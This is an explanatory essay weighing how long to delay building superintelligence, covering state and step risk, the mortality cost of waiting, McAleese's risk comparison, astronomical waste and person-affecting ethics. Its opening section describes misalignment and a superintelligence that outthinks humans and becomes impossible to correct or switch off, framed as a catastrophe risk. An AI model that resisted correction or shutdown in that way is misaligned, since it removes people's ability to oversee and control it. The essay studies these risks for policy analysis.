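# Safe superintelligence without a long delay: how to weigh speed against time for safety work

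## The choice between a limited and a long delay

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, including scientific research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at those tasks, and most writers treat it as the stage just before superintelligence. Several companies are trying to build both. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Superintelligence might cure most of the diseases people now die of, but it might also kill everyone. A central dispute in AI policy is now whether to delay building it, and for how long, so that researchers have time to make it safer.

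Much of the worry is about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Misalignment is more dangerous in a superintelligence than in a chatbot, because a system that can outthink every human opponent may be impossible to correct or switch off. The catastrophe probability is the chance that developing or launching superintelligence ends in human extinction or in permanent loss of human control, but people who quote a figure for it often have different events in mind. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, which a US senator cited in a speech covered by Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, is for extinction within a few decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simplest calculation uses the chance that everyone dies immediately at launch. Neither figure includes the chance that humans survive but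 permanently lose control.

By the end of 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were asking for limits. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to slow down but regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). On the same day Sam Altman of OpenAI called for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants much stricter limits. The bill he plans to reintroduce in January would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced systems until new safety regulations are in place, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Some people in the industry oppose any legal limits. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, called Amodei's essay the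 smartest version of a very dangerous idea and complained that Amodei has no plan for aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). His complaint is about who would have the power to stop AI development, and it doesn't show that proceeding at full speed is safe.

A limited delay has an end date or an exit condition and lasts from weeks to a few years. A long delay lasts about a decade or more, or has no end date. The two are easily confused. The Common Dreams article describes Anthropic as halting development of its most advanced models, but the company had made only a limited delay, postponing the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, as Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* correctly reports. Some proposals could turn out to be either. The campaign Stop the Race to Replace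 Humans, in *Say No To Reckless AI*, asks governments to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. However this ban is drafted, it could last four years or fifty, depending on how the science goes and what the public comes to think.

### First best and second best

The first best is the best outcome available if nobody's choices were constrained, and the second best is the best available once others have made their choices. At a concert, the first best is for everybody to stay seated, because then everybody can see the stage. If the front row stands up, the second best is for the people behind to stand too, so that they can at least see the band instead of somebody's back. It is therefore sound to advise the whole hall to sit, but poor advice to tell a person in row two to sit while the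 front row is standing.

The terms come from welfare economics, the study of which economic arrangements leave people better off. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave the idea its standard form in their 1956 article *The General Theory of Second Best*. They showed that if one condition for an ideal outcome cannot be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best course and can make things worse.

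Ideally, a single careful decision-maker would delay superintelligence for as long as the benefits of more safety work outweighed the harms of waiting, and would then launch it. No such decision-maker exists, and rivals, politics and weak enforcement constrain the real choice. If the most careful developer stops for three years and its four competitors carry on, superintelligence may arrive at about the same date from a less careful developer. The ideal wait can therefore be too long for a company acting alone. It can also be too short for a government. An agency that can enforce a flat ban on large training runs, but cannot measure from month to month how safe the methods have become, might do better with the ban even if the ideal wait is only two years. Anyone who recommends a number of years should therefore say whether it assumes an ideal decision-maker or these real constraints.

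### Three claims in one slogan

People who favour a limited delay often say that the best outcome is superintelligence that is both safe and soon. That phrase tends to cover three different claims, and accepting one does not commit anyone to the others.

The weakest claim is that safe and soon is better than safe and late. If safety is equal, an earlier date means fewer people die of things that superintelligence could have cured. Almost nobody denies this. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book calls for a global ban on advanced AI, seem to want superintelligence built eventually. Those who disagree either would not want superintelligence at any date or think very fast change is harmful in itself because institutions cannot adapt to it. The second group mostly drops its objection if "safe" includes an orderly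 transition.

The claim that sooner is better, other things equal, is easy to accept, but it is almost no help in deciding when to launch, because the risk depends on the date. The choice is more like launching in 2030 with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe or in 2040 with a 2 percent chance (both figures are invented).

The claim that the real trade-off favors a short delay is much stronger. It depends on how high the probability of catastrophe is now, how far a month of safety work lowers it (its safety productivity), and what is lost in each month of waiting and who loses it. Well-informed people disagree about these quantities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026)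 answers that getting the risk very small takes "many years of slowdown". Both could be right up to a point, since a fall from 20 percent to 5 percent is a great reduction but 5 percent is not very small. But Amodei also believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and there the two disagree about how hard the science is, not about whether the cures are worth having.

How much people want superintelligence therefore doesn't determine how long a delay they favour. Someone eager for it may favour a thirty-year wait because she thinks safety research is slow but steady, while someone who dreads it may favour hardly any wait because he thinks the research has stalled, somebody will launch regardless, and a delay would achieve nothing. Bostrom's model, which counts only people already alive, mostly yields waits of less than ten years, but under assumptions that a reader may reject.

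The remaining claim is that effort is better spent on work that makes AI safer without using time than on work that only buys time. This follows from "sooner is better" when two projects lower the probability of catastrophe by the same amount and one takes a year longer, but real projects are seldom so evenly matched. An agreement that holds the field back for two years may do more good than a monitoring tool if researchers spend those years studying systems that nobody could study before. Time also makes the tools more valuable, because a monitoring method that needs eight months of testing is no use to a developer who launches in six.

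The claim is strongest when developers are competing. A developer with rivals close behind may refuse any safety measure that takes three months, but readily adopt one that takes no extra time. If everyone would accept the delay, the second kind of measure loses that advantage, and the comparison comes down to which project lowers the risk more for the time and money it takes. So the claim needs evidence about how developers behave under pressure and about what the time-free methods can do.

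### State risk and step risk

Bostrom introduced the terms "state risk" and "step risk" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk is danger that accumulates with each month spent in a given situation, so waiting exposes the world to more of it. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are state risks for as long as the world lacks good defences against them. Step risk is danger that comes with each advance in capability, however fast or slowly developers make it, and waiting may protect the world from it.

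Suppose that causes unrelated to AI carry a 0.1 percent chance of global catastrophe per month. Suppose three advances separate today's systems from superintelligence, and each carries a 4 percent chance of catastrophe. At full pace, developers make one advance every six months and finish in 18 months, while at half pace they finish in 36 months. All these numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

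| Course taken | Months | State risk | Step risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pace | 18 | 1.8% | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| Half pace, each advance as dangerous as before | 36 | 3.5% | 11.5% | 14.7% |
| Half pace, extra time halves the danger of each advance | 36 | 3.5% | 5.9% | 9.2% |
| Full pace, better methods halve the danger of each advance | 18 | 1.8% | 5.9% | 7.6% |

(The totals come out a little below the sums because the world can suffer a final catastrophe only once.)

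Slowing down roughly doubles the state risk and by itself does nothing to reduce the step risk. Delay without safety work therefore raises the total risk from 13.1 to 14.7 percent. Delay helps only if people use the extra time to make the advances safer. In this example, a small improvement is enough to break even, since the extra year and a half has to lower the danger of each advance from 4 percent to about 3.4 percent. The bottom row shows the advantage of safety gains that take no time. Its risk is 1.6 points lower than in the row above because it avoids the additional 18 months, and this difference doesn't include ordinary deaths from causes such as cancer or old age during those months. The bottom row assumes that such methods exist.

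The mathematician Olle Häggström uses an analogy for step risk to argue against Amodei. A car is doing 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that the driver cannot see his own hand, and somebody proposes slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) repeats his conclusion that the driver has to stop the car. He is right if the fog is total, since the drop is just as deep at 50, but in thinner fog a slower driver has time to see the edge and brake. Amodei's case depends on the fog having thinned. He thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangerous ones, and that current models are a very rich source of insight into what goes wrong. The main question is whether studying them will reveal the dangers in time, which the analogy cannot settle.

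Bostrom prefers a medical comparison, in which a patient with heart disease weighs a small but accumulating daily risk against a dangerous operation that a better surgeon might perform later. The comparison usefully shows both kinds of risk together, but it omits that advances in AI can also change the daily risk. The timing of a delay can therefore matter as much as its length. If the second of the three advances gave attackers tools that raised the monthly risk from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, a year of waiting at that point would carry a risk of nearly 6 percent.

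### Timely progress as an aim of policy

The idea that AI policy should aim for speed as well as safety is about a decade old. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) first drafted *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* at Oxford University in 2016. They assumed, rather than argued, that superintelligence might come this century and asked what that would mean for policy, trying not to take sides among political philosophies.

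They called their method a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a set of political and moral views a person might start from, and its arrow shows which way the prospect of superintelligence should shift them. Someone who now gives an objective emphasis *X* should give it emphasis *f*(*X*) in the circumstances that superintelligence would bring. If *f* is a simple rule, such as "add a certain amount", then socialists and libertarians can both act on it while still disagreeing about *X*. If *f* differed in some peculiar way for every ideology, the method would be useless. The paper maintains that at least some simple patterns exist.

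The paper argues that progress matters more than usual because superintelligence could greatly and rapidly raise the ceiling on health, lifespan and wealth. The resulting aim, which it calls "expeditious progress", has two parts. The first is policy that leads with high probability to "the eventual development of safe superintelligence" and to its use in creating wealth. The second is "speedy AI progress, such that socially beneficial products and applications are made widely available" in good time. Because "eventual" applies to superintelligence and "speedy" to AI progress and its products, a government could meet this aim as worded by spreading useful AI quickly and taking decades over superintelligence. Elsewhere, the paper goes further and says that the larger gains should preferably come soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of them.

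Their next aim is safety. They ask for techniques that make superintelligence behave as intended "without excessive cost, delay, or performance penalty". This wording allows some delay. They care about this because developers racing to be first may invest less in safety research, refuse to wait while someone installs and tests a control method, and reject methods that use a lot of computing power or hamper performance. This is an early form of the argument that safety measures that take little time are especially valuable. It is a second-best argument, since it starts from how rivals behave.

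None of this determines how long the delay should be. The considerations indicate only which way policy should move, and two of them can conflict. Bostrom and colleagues want policymakers to give both progress and safety more weight than usual, but don't specify how to trade one against the other. They leave the balance between eventual success and early benefits to each actor's values. People who care a great deal about their own survival, or their family's, may judge a path largely by whether it is fast enough to save them. Bostrom and colleagues note that someone who heavily discounts the later years of a very long life might prefer to put off superintelligence until they are close to death.

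## Counting what a year of waiting costs

The case against delay usually starts with the number of people who die. Bostrom puts the toll at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is about right. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2025) reports United Nations projections of 62.4 million deaths for 2024 and 63.1 million for 2025. The World Health Organization's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 61 million for 2023. The Global Burden of Disease study, a separate international project, estimated 60.1 million for the same year, according to Medical Dialogues' *Non-communicable diseases now cause two-thirds of all deaths, Lancet study finds*. These differences are too small to affect an argument about delay. The total will grow as the world's population ages, and the UN projects 122.9 million deaths in 2100.

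### What people die of

The number of deaths from each cause is less certain than the total, because WHO has meaningful cause-of-death information for only about 12 million of the 61 million people who died in 2023 and relies on statistical models for most of the split. WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* uses these estimates to attribute 33 million deaths to the ten leading causes. The counts below come from two news reports on the same estimates, Népszava's *A szívkoszorúér-betegség maradt a világ legnagyobb gyilkosa, milliók halnak bele* and Nairametrics' *WHO says these 10 diseases claimed 33 million lives in one year* (2026). The range for diabetes is inferred from its rank.

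| Cause | Deaths in 2023 (millions) |
|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 9.5 |
| Stroke | 6.8 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.6 |
| Lower respiratory infections | 2.7 |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.1 |
| Diabetes | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Lung, trachea and bronchus cancers | 1.8 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 1.7 |
| Kidney diseases | 1.6 |
| Diarrhoeal diseases | 1.5 |
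| Everything else | 28 |

Doctors already know how to prevent many of these deaths. Clean water, soap and a rotavirus vaccine stop most fatal diarrhoea. Nearly 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, and better access to health care and cheap existing treatments could have saved most of them, according to Daily Sabah's *Global relapse in child mortality sees 4.9M under 5 dead in 2024* (2026). Even heart disease partly fits this pattern. Népszava reports that between 2000 and 2023, deaths from it fell by 18 percent in high-income countries but rose by three million worldwide. Researchers whose work Scimex covered think tackling known risks such as high blood sugar could prevent nearly half of all death and disability. The obstacles are mostly poverty, habit and weak health systems. A newly invented drug would not be enough to overcome them, though superintelligence might also help by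 making treatment cheap or people rich.

Dementia is different, because no existing treatment stops it and deaths from it have tripled since 2000. Curing diseases one at a time would also achieve less than the table suggests, because an 85-year-old saved from a heart attack by a new drug may die of dementia or cancer a few years later. Preventing most of the 62 million deaths, rather than briefly postponing them, would require slowing or reversing ageing itself, which Bostrom assumes superintelligence could do. If it brought only better treatments for particular diseases, the loss from each year of delay would be much smaller.

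### Illness and poverty

The average person also loses more than ten years to poor health. Life expectancy was 73.3 years in 2023, but healthy life expectancy was only 62.8, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). Health researchers measure illness and early death together in disability-adjusted life years, each equal to one lost year of healthy life. Heart disease alone accounted for 210 million of them in 2023, according to Nairametrics' *Global life expectancy rebounds near pre-COVID-19 level at 73.3 years* (2026). All diseases and injuries together accounted for about 2.8 billion, roughly a third of a year for every person alive.

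This unit suits the purpose better than a count of deaths because it gives more weight to the death of a child than to that of a 90-year-old, and it includes conditions such as depression and back pain that make life worse for decades. It already includes deaths, so adding a separate death count would count them twice. Pollution deaths are also easy to count twice. WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026) estimates that dirty air contributed to 6.6 million deaths in 2021, but most of those deaths are already in the table under heart disease, stroke and lung disease.

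The effect of a delay on poverty is harder to estimate. According to the WHO, health costs had caused or deepened the poverty of 1.6 billion people in 2022. A year of delay would prolong their poverty if superintelligence would have made them richer, which depends on who owns the systems and how governments share out the proceeds. People who are already comfortable would also spend another year at today's quality of life instead of a better one, though nobody knows how much better it would be.

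### Does delay kill people?

A delay causes someone's death only if superintelligence would otherwise have saved them. It would have to work as intended and find a cure, and the cure would have to reach the patient in time. Advocates of speed sometimes multiply 170,000 deaths a day by the number of days of delay without accounting for these conditions.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that delay would lead to more deaths if superintelligence were safe, but object that an unsafe one "kills exactly the same people". They think that outcome is close to certain. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent, the objection removes only a fifth of the expected benefit. If a successful launch would eventually prevent 70 percent of 62 million annual deaths, and the chance of success is 80 percent, then a year's delay results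 in about 35 million more deaths in expectation. The 70 and 80 percent figures are invented, and the estimate leaves out any reduction in risk from the extra year.

Their other objection applies at any level of risk. Medical research continues during a delay, and narrower AI can speed it up, so the only loss is the extra medical progress that superintelligence would have brought. If ordinary research would have cured a cancer by 2045, an earlier cure saves only the people who would have died of it before then. Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend preserving the brains of the dying so that later doctors can revive them. Nobody has revived a preserved human brain, and this suggestion relies on technology as speculative as the cures it would replace.

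### How fast cures could arrive

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), the best-known optimistic forecast, Amodei predicts that AI will compress the progress biologists would have made in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. By the end of that period, he expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's and perhaps double the human lifespan. The period begins when we have what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and running in millions of copies. That is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, so if Amodei is right, some of these cures might come before superintelligence, and delaying superintelligence would not delay them.

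Amodei argues for a speed-up of about ten times rather than a thousand because intelligence doesn't remove every obstacle. Cells take time to grow, experiments need physical equipment, and people have to agree to take part in trials. He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients and several years to detect a weak effect. They can detect a large effect sooner. Ageing treatments are harder to test, since directly testing whether one doubles lifespan would take most of a lifetime. Amodei hopes researchers will find measurable signs of ageing that can stand in for survival.

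The evidence from AI-designed drugs supports part of this. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and replaced months of laboratory work with a database search. But finding a protein's shape is an early step towards a drug. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed phase I trials, which mainly test safety, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase II, where researchers first look properly for a benefit, about 40 percent succeeded, which is roughly normal. The sample was small and the methods have improved since, but the results suggest that AI became good at designing molecules that behave well in the body before it became good at predicting which ones would treat disease.

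Rentosertib, a treatment for a scarring disease of the lungs, is one of the most advanced examples. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. Xu and colleagues reported a phase IIa trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, with 71 patients over 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is promising, but each group had fewer than twenty people. Finding the molecule took about 18 months, and getting it through this early trial took about four more years.

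After approval, a treatment still takes time to make and deliver. Factories can mass-produce pills, but a therapy grown from each patient's own cells is much harder to scale up. COVID-19 vaccines were authorised within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, and a year after that more than half of the world's population had received a dose. Effective drug combinations for HIV arrived in the mid-1990s, yet deaths in 2023 were still only 62 percent below their 2000 level, according to WHO figures reported by Nairametrics. COVID vaccination had governments' full attention and took only a few injections, while HIV needs daily treatment for life. A therapy for ageing might attract as much money and urgency as the COVID vaccines but still depend on clinics, as HIV treatment does. Those clinics are improving slowly, and WHO's index of basic health coverage rose only from 68 to 71 between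 2015 and 2023.

Amodei thinks that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Bostrom is more cautious about AI systems just short of AGI. He says they are unlikely to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need trials and worldwide distribution. But in his simple model, the death rate drops as soon as superintelligence is successfully launched. Superintelligence would start with the same clinics and factories, so an immediate drop is hard to explain unless it can replace most human trials with simulation and build its own supply chains within months.

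### Why a late start still costs lives

A year's delay can lead to many deaths even if the cures take ten years after launch to reach most people. The people dying now would have died either way, but a later launch also delays every benefit that follows. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, nobody benefits for the first seven years after launch, and the number of deaths prevented then rises over four years to 40 million a year.

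| Year | Deaths prevented, launch in 2030 | Deaths prevented, launch in 2031 | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2038 | 10 million | 0 | 10 million |
| 2039 | 20 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| 2040 | 30 million | 20 million | 10 million |
| 2041 | 40 million | 30 million | 10 million |
| 2042 and later | 40 million a year | 40 million a year | 0 |

The delay causes 40 million deaths, the same number as if cures reached everyone on the day of launch, but the lag changes who dies. A man who dies of cancer in 2030 loses nothing from the delay, because none of the launch dates being considered would have saved him. The people who die because of the delay are those who die between 2038 and 2041, and none of them can know it in 2030. If the number of deaths rises in a straight line to the UN's figure for 2100, annual deaths will be about 8 million higher by the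 mid-2030s than in 2025, so a long lag could slightly increase the number of people who die because of the delay.

The one-for-one shift fails if something other than superintelligence holds up the cures. Suppose poor countries won't have enough clinics to deliver them until 2041, whatever AI developers do. Then a launch in 2031 might save as many people there as a launch in 2030. A government that spent the year of delay training nurses and setting up trial networks could also shorten the lag and save some of the people who would otherwise die because of the delay. A long lag gives ordinary medicine more time to catch up, so some of the 40 million might survive without superintelligence. And someone who discounts future benefits will give all of these lives less weight. A lag reduces the loss from waiting only to the extent that one of these conditions holds.

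### The other risks of waiting

A war or an engineered pandemic could also strike during a year of delay. COVID-19 gives a rough scale for disasters short of extinction. According to WHO, the world had 22.1 million more deaths from 2020 to 2023 than expected from past trends, and in the worst year, 2021, deaths were almost 18 percent above the expected level. One such pandemic every fifty years would average about 440,000 deaths a year, less than 1 percent of ordinary mortality. These dangers therefore matter to the case against delay mainly if the next disaster could be far worse, up to human extinction.

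McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compares risks of that size. An existential risk is a danger of human extinction or of some equally permanent ruin. An extra year gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but leaves the world without a safe superintelligence to protect it from everything else. Delay therefore lowers the total risk when

*s* > *b*,

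where *s* is the number of percentage points that a year of alignment work takes off the risk from AI and *b* is the number of points that other dangers add in that year. When *b* is larger, it is better to speed up.

McAleese's guess for *s* is 1. He thought that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers might need about 50 years to bring this close to zero. For *b* he relies on the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and at 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes together. With other environmental damage and natural pandemics added, these state risks come to about 0.003 points a year, some 300 times less than *s*. If there were no other dangers, McAleese says, the world could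 wait a thousand years without much risk building up. (It would be about 3 percent.)

New technologies other than AI are a much larger danger. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. McAleese adds Ord's estimates for other human-made and unforeseen dangers and gets a total of about 8 percent, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, so a year of waiting still removes about twelve times as much risk as it adds. In practice, the danger would jump whenever a dangerous technology arrived, and McAleese accepts that at some point the risk of such a jump could outweigh the benefit of another year of alignment work.

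He also argues that his guess for *s* need only be correct to within a factor of ten. That is true for asteroids and nuclear war but not for new technologies, where an *s* of 0.1 would barely exceed a *b* of 0.08 and waiting would have almost no advantage. His condition is sound, but the result depends on safety productivity, which he estimated by intuition, and on what people do about the other technologies. If governments slowed dangerous kinds of synthetic biology and sped up work on vaccines, *b* would fall and a longer wait for superintelligence would be safer. McAleese favours this approach, which Bostrom named differential technological development.

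### Growing out of danger

Some economists think that faster progress in general might make the world safer. According to Bostrom's summary, a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", when it can already build technologies that might destroy it but is still too poor to pay for much protection. Faster growth could shorten this period. Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell developed the argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), which describes two mechanisms.

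One is simply that the world spends less time at each level of technology. Let *A* be the level of technology, *g* the speed at which it rises, and δ(*A*) the danger per year at that level. The danger that builds up between two levels is then

∫ δ(*A*) / *g* d*A*,

and doubling *g* halves it. If a dangerous stretch of progress would take 40 years at a risk of 0.2 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe along the way is about 7.7 percent. At twice the speed it takes 20 years and the chance is about 3.9 percent. The other mechanism is wealth. As people get richer, another holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they are willing to give up more for safety. Risk then rises at first and later falls, and growth brings the fall forward.

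Both mechanisms concern economy-wide growth and state risk. They are much less relevant to superintelligence, where most of the danger people fear is step risk. Going faster doesn't reduce step risk, and can increase it if developers test less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this, and conclude that acceleration usually helps unless it adds enough danger directly or policy fails badly enough. People who want to delay superintelligence are worried about those exceptions. So although the model is a decent argument against slowing the whole economy, it is a weak one against testing a single technology for an extra year.

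AI may make several of these other dangers worse on the way to superintelligence, which is a further problem with treating it as their cure. Bostrom says systems close to AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons, enable swarms of autonomous drones, destabilise politics, or raise the stakes between great powers until they go to war. Any of these would raise *b*. Suppose such systems multiplied Ord's figure for engineered pandemics by ten, to about 0.33 points a year. Waiting would still pass McAleese's test if each year added 1 point of safety, as he guesses, but would fail if each year added 0.3.

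Bostrom sees this as a reason to keep the wait short once developers have reached that level. It is equally a reason to stop before they reach it, since the added danger would not arise without those systems. Stopping would do less about the danger from existing systems, because a ban on training new models doesn't erase copies of the old ones.

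## Deciding whose interests count

Most of the harm from waiting falls on people who are alive today. Extinction would kill them too, but it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born afterwards. How long to delay therefore depends on whether those later lives count. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. The impersonal view also counts the interests of people who will exist only if humanity survives.

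Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree by decades about when to launch superintelligence if they differ on whose interests count. Without superintelligence or some other medical breakthrough, everybody alive today will be dead in about 120 years. Bostrom makes this point by changing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". If only people alive today count, extinction brings forward deaths that were coming anyway. If later generations count too, extinction is completely different from those deaths, because it also prevents anyone else from being born.

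### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the best-known argument for patience, though it begins as an argument for haste. Most of the energy from stars is going unused. The local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars, and if an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If each lived for a century, every second of delay would lose about 3 × 10¹³ potential lives, hundreds of times the number of people who have ever lived. Bostrom rounds this up to 10¹⁴. If the civilisation ran human minds on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible, no matter whose, seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

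The conclusion reverses once the loss from delay is set beside the whole of what is at stake. Galaxies last for billions of years. Let *T* be the number of years for which people could use them, *p* the chance that humanity survives to do so, and *d* a delay. The expected value of the future is then proportional to *p*(*T* − *d*). A delay that raises *p* by one percentage point is worth having if

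(*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*) > *pT*.

If *T* is a billion years and *p* is fairly high, this holds for any delay shorter than about ten million years. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles the stars and care very little about when it does.

People who quote the loss per second as a reason for speed therefore draw the opposite conclusion from the paper's. The phrase "astronomical waste" adds to the confusion because some writers use it for the loss from extinction. *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry written for the effective altruism movement, suggests calling that loss "astronomical stakes" and keeping "waste" for the loss from delay.

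Nobody could wait ten million years, because something else would kill everyone first. McAleese took a risk of 0.08 percent a year from Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI. At that rate, humanity would have about an even chance of lasting 900 years. For someone with the impersonal view, these other dangers limit how long a delay is sensible, and the starlight that goes unused in the meantime hardly matters.

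### The argument for speed

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also considers utilitarians who count only existing people, and he thinks they should accept a modified version of his conclusion. Extinction would deprive existing people of the very long lives that advanced technology might give them, so they too have a strong interest in safety. But they have to be alive when the technology arrives, which gives them a reason to want it soon. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom develops the argument from existing people's interests and leaves the impersonal analysis for later. His arguments for patience and for speed don't contradict each other, because they start from different premises.

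In its simplest form, the 2026 argument compares an average of 40 more years of life without superintelligence to 1,400 years with it, which assumes people would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. On these figures, launching now rather than never raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that everyone dies is below 97 percent.

That result assumes that people have no other way to live so long. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, points out that people with the person-affecting view should start worrying about extinction again once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life by other means. If ordinary medicine had a 10 percent chance of giving people the same 1,400 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 87 percent, and with a 50 percent chance it would fall to 49 percent. Bostrom agrees that a foreseeable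 breakthrough against ageing would justify a much longer wait. When readers of the paper raised cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, he said that progress there would have the same effect, but that hardly anyone signs up for it. He was more hopeful that AI short of superintelligence might speed up research on ageing.

### Old and young, rich and poor

Even if only people alive today count, some have more reason to hurry than others. Suppose, using invented figures, that launching superintelligence today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and that ten more years of safety work would reduce that to 5 percent. The survival rates below are rounded figures for a rich country.

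| Age now | Chance of surviving ten years | Chance of surviving a launch today | Chance of living to and surviving a launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40% | 80% | 38% |
| 50 | 95% | 80% | 90% |
| 20 | 99% | 80% | 94% |

The 80-year-old should want the launch today and the other two should want to wait. Waiting is better for anyone with more than an 84 percent chance of surviving the ten years. In rich countries, people drop below that level between the ages of 65 and 70. Only about a tenth of the world's population is over 65, so in this example most people would do better to wait.

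Bostrom's timing models obscure this because they give everybody the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. He derives that rate from an average of 40 remaining years of life, but it is about three times the actual world death rate and close to the rate for people in their early seventies. At that rate, only 78 percent of people would survive the ten years, and launching today would look better for the average person. Using real ages would tend to make the optimal wait longer.

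Health and wealth matter as well as age. Somebody who is in constant pain or very poor has less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Poor countries have young populations, but Bostrom argues that this only narrows the gap in remaining years of life, so poor people can still expect to die sooner on average. His argument assumes that the benefits reach them. If treatments reached poor countries ten years after they reached rich ones, as effective HIV drugs did in many places, the poor would run the same risk at launch but benefit later.

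Prioritarians think that a benefit of the same size matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. In Bostrom's example, a rich man who is out of cash and needs a taxi might get as much use from a hundred-dollar bill as a poor man would, but a prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor man. Bostrom argues that prioritarians should want an earlier launch than other people who count only the living, because the worst-off have the most to gain and the old and sick among them cannot wait for better odds.

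The argument is less straightforward for age than for poverty, because the old have fewer years left but have already lived more, so it isn't obvious whether they or the young are worse off. Bostrom doesn't think the years already lived should count against the old. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment, when there is only one dose, and he finds it implausible that the younger child has the stronger claim. Total lifespan seems to him a better measure. In rich countries, people now aged about 80 have the shortest expected lifespans, since centenarians have already outlived most people and children will benefit from decades of medical progress. Prioritising people around 80 again favours an early launch, though he is unsure whether the same holds in poor countries, where many infants die.

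These comparisons all rank people by how they would fare without a launch. A prioritarian could instead rank them by how their lives actually turn out. A launch that killed everyone would kill about two billion children under 15, who would have had the shortest lives. On this ranking, concern for the worst-off becomes a reason for caution. To support his conclusion, Bostrom therefore has to defend his way of ranking people as well as prioritarianism.

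### Is seventy years enough?

The "full cup" view holds that it is bad to die before about seventy, but that living much longer adds little because the person has already had a full life. It resembles the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which gives priority in health care to people who haven't yet had a normal lifespan. But if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would be 500 years, while the full cup view would still count about seventy years as a full life.

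Anyone who accepts the full cup view should favour a considerably later launch. On this view, most of the extra centuries that superintelligence might bring would be worth little, although a better quality of life would still be worth having. The old would have little to gain or lose in years, while the young could lose most of a full life if the launch failed. A prioritarian would therefore give extra weight to the young, who have time to wait.

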